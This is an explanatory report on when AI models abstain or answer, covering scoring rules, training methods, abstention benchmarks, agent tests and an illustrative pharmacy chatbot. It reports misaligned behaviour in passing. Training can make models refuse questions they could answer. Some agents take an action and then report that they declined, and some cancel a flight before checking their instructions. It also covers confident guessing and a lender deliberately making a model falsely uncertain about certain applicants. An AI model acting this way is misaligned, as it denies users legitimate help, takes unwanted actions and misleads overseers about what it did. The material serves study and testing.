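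### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models keep guessing because developers choose models and training methods by these scores. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

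The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and answering at 80% scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam.

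Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores on 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score with a stated 1-point penalty, without → with safeguard |
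|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard looks harmful for every model. Under the stated penalty, it helps every one.

However, stating the rule did not make the models follow it. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Users also rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so a model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request.

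### How an error penalty can silence a model

Developers can use the same scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. An ideal learner would learn to answer exactly when its chance of being right was above t. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can instead push a model towards refusing everything, including questions it can answer.

The problem starts when a model answers nearly every question and loses points overall, because answering less often then raises its average reward. If the model uses largely the same internal mechanism to decide whether to answer each question, training that discourages answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.

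Once a model rarely answers, training does almost nothing to make it answer more often. If a is the probability of answering, the reward's effect is multiplied by a(1 − a), and so is the pull from the penalty that developers usually add for moving away from the original model. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. The developer may not notice the problem, because the average reward keeps rising towards zero and the training curve looks like progress. In one experiment, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

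GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, can also erase the penalty that the designer chose for wrong answers. It compares several replies to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. The answer's reward becomes +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty was. The designer may have set a penalty of 4.5 points, under which the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but the model learns to answer whenever that likelihood is above 50%.

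Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Alongside a reward for correctness, it earns

1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies a threshold only after training. Because the model always gives a report, no decision can become so rare that training loses its grip on it. In their tests at two model sizes, this raised coverage, accuracy and the quality of the confidence reports together.

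### Rewarding a better ranking of answers

Accurate confidence reports, like rescaled scores, don't guarantee that right answers rank above wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the ranking itself in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* describes SelectLLM, an earlier fine-tuning method that also trained models on the trade-off between coverage and errors.

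Luo and colleagues' method, RLSR, sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence. Each right answer earns a weight that grows with its rank, and each wrong answer loses the same weight. In a batch of four, the weights from least to most confident are

0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08,

so a mistake made with the highest confidence costs about eight times as much as one made with the lowest. These weights come from the formula for the area under the risk-coverage curve. The real batches had 1,536 answers.

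After training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the RLSR model got 66.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 53.5% for a model trained with a reward for calibrated confidence and 45.5% for one rewarded for accuracy alone. On medical exam questions, where the target was at least 75% accuracy, the RLSR model answered only 3% of the test set and got 78.9% of those right, or about 30 out of 38. The exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 35%, above the 25% that the target allows, so the test is too small to show that the model met the target.

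CARE, a later method from Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, targets specific error limits. For each of several limits, it finds the confidence threshold that would meet that limit in the current batch, then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a right answer with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.04 and one with 0.3 loses 0.04. CARE also rewards varied confidence values, because models tend to reuse round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. This creates ties among the most confident answers, where a strict limit needs fine distinctions.

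The CARE model could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 0.8% for a model trained on the squared-error score. Che and colleagues recommend that score, so their repair may prevent a collapse but still rank answers too coarsely to meet strict error limits. Both percentages assume the best threshold for the test answers themselves, so with a threshold set on a calibration set, the models could probably answer fewer questions within the limit.

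Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested RLSR on the mathematics questions, where it ranked answers worse than calibration training did. Luo and colleagues found the opposite. Each team's results favour its own method, and differences in training settings could explain much of this, so it seems unsettled which method ranks answers better.

### Better answers or better abstention

All these methods train a model both to answer and to abstain, so a lower error rate could come from better answers or from more abstentions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by counting how many of the original mistakes become correct answers and how many become abstentions.

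Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After abstention training, it declines to answer 300 questions, 240 of which it used to get wrong. Training also improves its answers to the other 700, for a net reduction of 50 errors. That leaves 400 − 240 − 50 = 110 errors, or 15.7% of the answers. A threshold on the original model's confidence could also have withheld 240 wrong answers, but it could not have corrected the other 50 errors.

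Zhang and colleagues applied this count to TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. Abstaining when agreement between repeated answers fell below a threshold did equally well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage over this method came from answering questions better.

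They then trained models for accuracy alone and afterwards set a threshold using a probe on the model's internal values. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Each row compares the systems at the same coverage. R-Tuning fine-tunes on examples labelled by what the model knows, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method designed to prevent collapse.

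| Abstention method | Trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model, which needs no retraining. The comparison with TruthRL was much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL's reward, the accuracy-trained system had lower error rates in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its error rate was 5 percentage points lower on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

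The threshold's clearer advantage is that a developer can move it at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even with retraining. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. For short factual questions, training for accuracy and adding a threshold therefore seems the better starting point. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and agents to future work, and an agent may need to hold back partway through a task, before there is a finished answer to score.

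### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can try to change its behaviour through instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence, tell it how answers are scored, and add five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The main version gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which tests many little-known facts.

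| Method | Coverage | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53% |
| Told to reply "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% |

The plain instruction made the models refuse too often. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, and the small model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions. I-CALM avoided this, but 36% of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong. The payoffs justified answering only when the model was at least 70% likely to be right, so at most about 30% should have been wrong.

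A simple threshold did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini, while I-CALM did better on the other two models. The announced payoff for abstaining had the most effect of I-CALM's three parts. The method is easy enough to be worth trying, but a developer would have to measure the resulting error rate, since the stated payoffs don't determine it.

### Caution that does not carry over

A model can learn when to abstain on one set of questions and still misjudge when to abstain on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer from Qwen3-14B was right. On TriviaQA, which supplied the selector's training questions, the selector achieved 30.9% coverage with a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% coverage and a 23.0% error rate for a threshold on the original model's calibrated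 confidence.

The researchers calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It scored better there than the original threshold but worse than refusing every question. At a required confidence of 85%, a system scores above zero only if more than 85% of its answers are right, so even moderate overconfidence on new questions can eliminate the benefit.

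Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself by reinforcement learning and found no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence about what larger training runs could achieve.

Some of the caution models learn in training carries over to unfamiliar subjects, but the effect is smaller. RLSR training on HotpotQA raised accuracy on the most confident tenth of answers by 20 percentage points on questions like those in training, but by 3 points on other subjects. In CARE's tests, a model trained on HotpotQA could answer 23.6% of questions on other subjects at a 5% error rate, about twice the 12.3% it could answer after calibration training.

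### Inside the decision to answer

Models sometimes answer even when their internal values contain evidence that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced how this happens in ten open models. Before writing anything, a model computes a score for every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

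The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about answerability. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of these questions. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the margin was 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's components to find which ones determine whether it answers or abstains. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering act mostly in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

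Amplifying the abstaining components to 1,000 times their normal strength barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. A small classifier that uses the circuit's activity to decide whether to answer was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, with 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. The improvement carried over to new benchmarks.

This supports leaving the model unchanged and reading its internal signals from outside, as a probe does. However, the benchmarks mostly contain questions that nobody could answer, such as those with a supporting document removed. A model's signals may be weaker when a question has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

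### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm if they leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that an agent treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and only for the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. In their model, the probability of choosing a stated reward is proportional to

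exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the stated reward),

where β describes how reliably the designer chooses well.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The true reward might treat a square of lava as harmless or count it as −100. Training included no lava, so both possibilities give the same total there, and the stated reward is no evidence for either. If a path over three squares of lava saves four steps at one point each, it gains 4 points if lava is harmless and loses almost 300 otherwise. A planner that considers the worst plausible reward goes around the lava. In simulated grid worlds, such a planner entered lava much less often than an agent that followed the stated reward literally.

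The drawback is that harmless new features look just as suspicious as dangerous ones. An agent that assumes the worst about everything new may never do anything useful outside its training conditions. It also can only be cautious about features it can tell apart from familiar ones.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter extend this pessimism to how the world works in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes hands control to a mentor and learns from what the mentor does. Under assumptions about the set of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less often. The design ignores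 limits on computing power, so it shows only that such caution is possible in principle.

Many learning algorithms keep their average error low by trying everything, which is unacceptable when a single error can be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is 37%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is less than 0.01%.

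They prove that, without assumptions about how complicated the mentor's behaviour is, any algorithm must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their own algorithm asks for help when the mentor has not shown its proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the share of steps on which the algorithm asks falls towards zero over time, and so does its shortfall compared with the mentor. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends this result to settings where each action affects what the agent faces next.

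These guarantees require a mentor who behaves safely and answers before the agent has to act. The San Francisco blackout showed that a timely answer can't be taken for granted. The guarantees also require a measure of similarity that reflects differences in danger. Commands to delete two different folders may differ by a single character, and an agent that compares them as text could treat permission for one as permission for the other.

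## Testing the behaviour outside the assured region

Developers who have added fallbacks and trained a model to hold back still need to test how the system behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A region is usually weakly assured because few examples from it exist, so testers have to use stand-ins. They might remove a key fact from ordinary questions, or leave one group of users' data out of training and treat that group as new.

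A substitute test input can differ from the inputs it is meant to imitate. For example, *Knowing When to Abstain* removes essential details from medical questions to make abstaining the right response, but annotators thought abstaining was right for only 38 of 49 questions. If a tester assumed it was right every time, a doctor who agreed with the annotators would score only 78%.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their medicines and pass difficult ones to a pharmacist. The chain needs to know how the chatbot will respond when a customer asks something the developers did not prepare for.

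### Holding out whole regions

A random test sample comes from the same regions as the training data, so it shows little about new ones. To imitate a new region, the developer has to keep a whole region out of training, the calibration set and every decision about thresholds. The pharmacy's developer could set aside all questions about children, finish the system, and then test it on those questions.

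Near-copies of training examples can spoil such a test, so Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, kept all versions of the same maths problem in one part of their data. A company that builds on someone else's language model can't remove a subject from that model's training data, but it can test the system on events from after the training data ended, as *DeclineCraft* (2026) does with recent web pages.

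*DeclineCraft* also checks whether models had already seen those pages. GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cut-off is earlier than any of the pages, scored 19.8% without looking anything up. No model with an unpublished cut-off scored higher, so the check found no sign of a leak. However, abstentions count as zero, so a model that had seen the pages but often abstained could still pass the check.

Testing several regions at increasing distance from the assured one shows where the protection weakens. The pharmacy's results might look like this, per 100 questions:

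| Questions about | Model alone would get wrong | Passed to a pharmacist | Wrong answers given to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Teenagers | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Young children | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Newborns | 40 | 97 | 1 |

The model does worst on questions about newborns, but customers get the most wrong answers about young children and teenagers. Questions about these older groups are unusual enough to cause errors but often too ordinary to trigger the monitor, like the near-OOD images that most detectors miss. A developer who tested only questions about newborns would wrongly conclude that the system was safe for all children.

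Each held-out region can test how the system handles unfamiliar inputs only once. If the developer uses the failures on teenagers to improve the system, teenagers are no longer an unfamiliar group, and the final test needs a different group.

### Triggering the fallback and loading the whole system

A fallback can fail even when the monitor works, so testers should trigger it deliberately. They can feed the system a falsely low confidence score, disconnect the medicines database, or log all the pharmacists out.

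*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should stop or ask. In some pairs, the second task involves a failed tool. GPT-5.5 handled both tasks correctly in 76.1% of these pairs, the best result of 17 models, while the worst model did so in 25.1%.

Testing each part separately can miss problems that appear only under load. Suppose the chatbot gets 600 questions an hour and normally passes 5% of them, or 30, to pharmacists. Four pharmacists who spend three minutes on each question can handle 80 an hour. If a product recall raises the share to 40%, they get 240 questions an hour, and the queue grows by 160 every hour.

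The chain might limit waits to ten minutes. The pharmacists finish about 13 questions in that time, so once 13 are waiting, the chatbot tells further customers to phone their local store. But if the same pharmacists answer the phones, the fallback only moves the queue to the phones. The hotline for stuck robotaxis slowed in a similar way during the San Francisco blackout. A load test therefore has to include the chatbot, the pharmacists and the phones at once, preferably with a fault such as a slow database.

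After launch, the chain should track the abstention rate for each region. A rise may mean that customers are asking new kinds of question, and a fall may mean that the monitor has stopped working. Pharmacists should also check a random sample of the answers the chatbot gave and the ones it withheld, since the rate doesn't show whether it was right to give or withhold them.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
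|---|---|
| Wrong answers given | Wrong answers as a share of the answers given, and as a share of all questions |
| Right answers withheld | Share of the model's right answers that the system held back |
| Missed alarms | Share of inputs outside the assured region that did not trigger the monitor |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the first sign of trouble until the fallback has finished |

Testers have to record what the model would have answered so that they can count the right answers the system withheld. A missed alarm shows that the monitor can't be relied on there, even if the model's answer was right.

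The safe state for a robot may be a complete stop, while the pharmacy reaches its safe state when the customer has reliable help. Testers should report the slowest cases as well as the average, because if 99 customers wait one minute and one waits three hours, the average is still under three minutes.

All four measures need separate figures for each region, because an overall figure can hide a weak one.

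### Problems with a single score

Researchers often summarise a risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this average gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
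| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1 and 20 | 9, 10 and 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Average selective risk | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Average share of all questions answered wrongly | 5.3% | 8.3% |

System A is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, but its average selective risk is much higher. Its most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% when it answers one question, 50% when it answers two, and so on. That one mistake accounts for 18.0 of the 18.2 percentage points.

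Traub and colleagues propose the measure in the last row. At each threshold, it divides the number of wrong answers by all questions, including those the system withheld. With accuracy a and a large test set, it equals

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

so it always improves when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. Some of the confident "mistakes" behind the old rankings were images with ambiguous or incorrect labels.

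The new measure is better for comparing methods, but the system that scores higher on it can still be the wrong choice for a particular use. If the pharmacy needs a threshold so strict that the chatbot answers only the top five questions, system A gets one wrong and system B gets none. Traub and colleagues recommend judging a specific application at its own threshold, so the pharmacy should compare the systems' error rates at the threshold it needs.

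### How language models do on abstention tests

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. The benchmark covers six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false assumption.
- The answer may have changed since training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
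- The background lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

In one example, a vet has prescribed a drug at 5 mg per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight.

Another language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models could come from the judge's mistakes.

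Across 20 models, abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost none on a medical set. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, even on maths and science. Giving one of them more time to reason made its answers more accurate but didn't make it abstain more, and made it abstain less on one dataset. The reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

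These models are now old, but some later tests gave similar results. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models that plan robots' actions, more reasoning made models in the GPT-5.4 family abstain less often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

However, more reasoning does not always prevent abstention. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at high reasoning effort on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The models saw each question in two versions, one with the right answer and one with another wrong option in its place. Both versions let the models abstain. The last column is an estimate from the published rates.

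| Model | Abstains when the right answer is offered | Abstains when it is missing | Accuracy of answers when the right one is offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake. That seems too strict, because a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain, and Astra was nearly always right when it answered.

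The second column is more worrying. Astra chose the right answer to about 34% of the questions when that answer was among the options. When the right answer was missing, Astra abstained only 11 percentage points more often, so it seems to have picked a wrong option for most of the questions it had got right. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

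The format of a test can also affect its results. *Knowing When to Abstain* tests models on four versions of each medical question, with or without the essential details and with or without an option to abstain. Adding the option generally increased models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Customers at the pharmacy won't offer the chatbot an option to abstain, so a good result with that option could be misleading. The pharmacy would have to test the chatbot without it to check whether the chatbot raises doubts unprompted. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removes "I don't know" from the choices in an older benchmark and also scores whether a model explains what is missing after it declines.

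*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests a system that breaks each scientific claim or question into conditions and compares each condition with published evidence. Its confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition. Accuracy differed only modestly across six language models, but withholding the least confident results reduced errors substantially.

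However, the score can be high even when the evidence supports only part of the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in pregnant women, and the evidence clearly shows that it lowers blood pressure but doesn't mention pregnancy. The paper's rule for questions needs only one supported condition to answer "yes", and that same condition gives the answer high confidence.

### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

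To test whether an agent stops when it should, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Liu and colleagues inspect the record of the agent's actions and use another model to grade its final message. Their tasks come in pairs, with one task the agent should carry out and one it should refuse. The agent has to get both right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

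Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5% of the 263 pairs. On average, the 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were about equally likely to stop whether the task was to write a report or to change something, such as by sending money.

In 2.6% of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent took the action and then reported that it had declined. A test that checked only the final message would have counted these as successes. In another 17.8% of cases, the agent stopped without explaining why, which did no direct harm but gave the user no reason to step in. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

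### Whether caution carries over

A system's results can depend heavily on which kind of test case stands in for inputs outside the assured region. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents got 67% of pairs right when they lacked a suitable tool, but 28% when their sources disagreed. The robot planners in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in an instruction was missing, but 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

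Some training does carry over to new subjects. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models on a single problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial price per minute missing. The models learned to respond, without any reminder, the way they did when told to abstain if necessary. After ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions in maths, history and science, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu put the missing price back into the training problem, the gain disappeared.

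However, all the unanswerable test questions also lacked information, so the result shows that caution can carry over between subjects, but not whether it can carry over between reasons for abstaining. In Kirichenko and colleagues' study of one model's training, early stages made the model abstain more for most reasons, but less when the background lacked a detail.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger model. They report that this skill also carried over to the new subjects and datasets they tested.

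Their work also shows why developers should retest a model's ability after such training. After one simple method, models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. A damaged model may still correctly predict which problems it could solve before the training, so Yang and colleagues compare its predictions with what it can solve now.

Testing a system on thousands of questions from one held-out region provides evidence about only that region. If a developer holds out ten regions in turn and the system passes on all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of failing in another region is 26%. This bound assumes that the new region comes from the same source as the ten, which is hard to justify for situations nobody has thought of.

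### Checking that abstention is honest

An institution could make its model falsely uncertain about people it wants to turn away, then use that uncertainty as an excuse. A lender, for example, could send these applicants into a long review without formally rejecting them, so regulators may not notice.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that this is easy. They trained a credit model to be less confident about people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Its accuracy for this group stayed close to 94%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

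Their proposed audit looks for people about whom the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the lender prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the model:

1. The lender commits to a model, so that it can't swap in another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies examples with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the confidence scores came from the committed model.
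4. The calculation groups the examples by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group.
5. The auditor learns only whether every difference is below an agreed limit.

The training aimed for about 60% confidence in the targeted applicants, which would leave a gap of about 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The measured gap at that confidence level was 11 points, presumably because applicants with genuinely uncertain outcomes had similar scores. An audit with a lenient limit could miss such a gap, so auditors should also compare confidence with accuracy separately for groups that the lender might want to exclude.

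The audit can't detect the manipulation if its examples don't include the targeted people. It also can't show intent, because models can be poorly calibrated by accident. A lender could evade the audit by collecting so little data on a group that the model really is inaccurate for them, since low confidence would then be justified. The lender could also leave the model unchanged and set a stricter threshold for that group, so auditors also need to inspect the wrapper that applies the threshold.

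Computing time is another limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the credit model and 333 seconds for an image model, or about seven minutes and nearly four days, respectively, for 1,000 examples. Large language models would take far longer with the same methods.

### An acceptance record for the pharmacy

Before launch, the pharmacy chain can record its evidence and decisions in one place. Suppose the chain requires 95% confidence that at most 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong in each region where it is allowed to answer.

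| Region or condition | Evidence | What the system does | Test of that behaviour | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 200 common medicines, English | 20 errors in 4,000 answers; upper bound 0.7% | Answers, or asks a pharmacist if confidence is low | Withheld 9% of right answers | Chief pharmacist |
| The same in Spanish | 4 errors in 1,000 answers; upper bound 0.9% | The same | Withheld 14% of right answers | Chief pharmacist |
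| Children | 6 errors in 300 answers; upper bound 3.9% | Sends every question to a pharmacist | Monitor missed 10 of 500 questions; customers got 2 wrong answers | Independent safety board |
| Other languages | None | Gives the number of an interpreter service | Monitor missed none of 600 messages in 12 languages | Independent safety board |
| More than 13 questions waiting | Load test of the chatbot, pharmacists and phones | Sends customers to a phone line with its own staff | Failed with store phones; with the new line, the longest wait was 9 minutes | Independent safety board |

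The ten missed questions about children didn't mention that the patient was a child. The developers therefore made the chatbot ask who will take the medicine before it gives a dose. They have now seen those 500 questions, so they need new ones to test the change.

The chief pharmacist may add a medicine once the chatbot has met the 1% target on fresh questions about it. The safety board decides whether the chatbot may answer questions about children, because errors there could do more harm and the developers have an interest in approving their own system. Any pharmacist on duty can narrow a region without waiting for new tests.

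The record applies to one version of the model, together with its thresholds, instructions and staffing. If the supplier releases a new version, the chain keeps using the old one until the new one passes the same tests on fresh questions.
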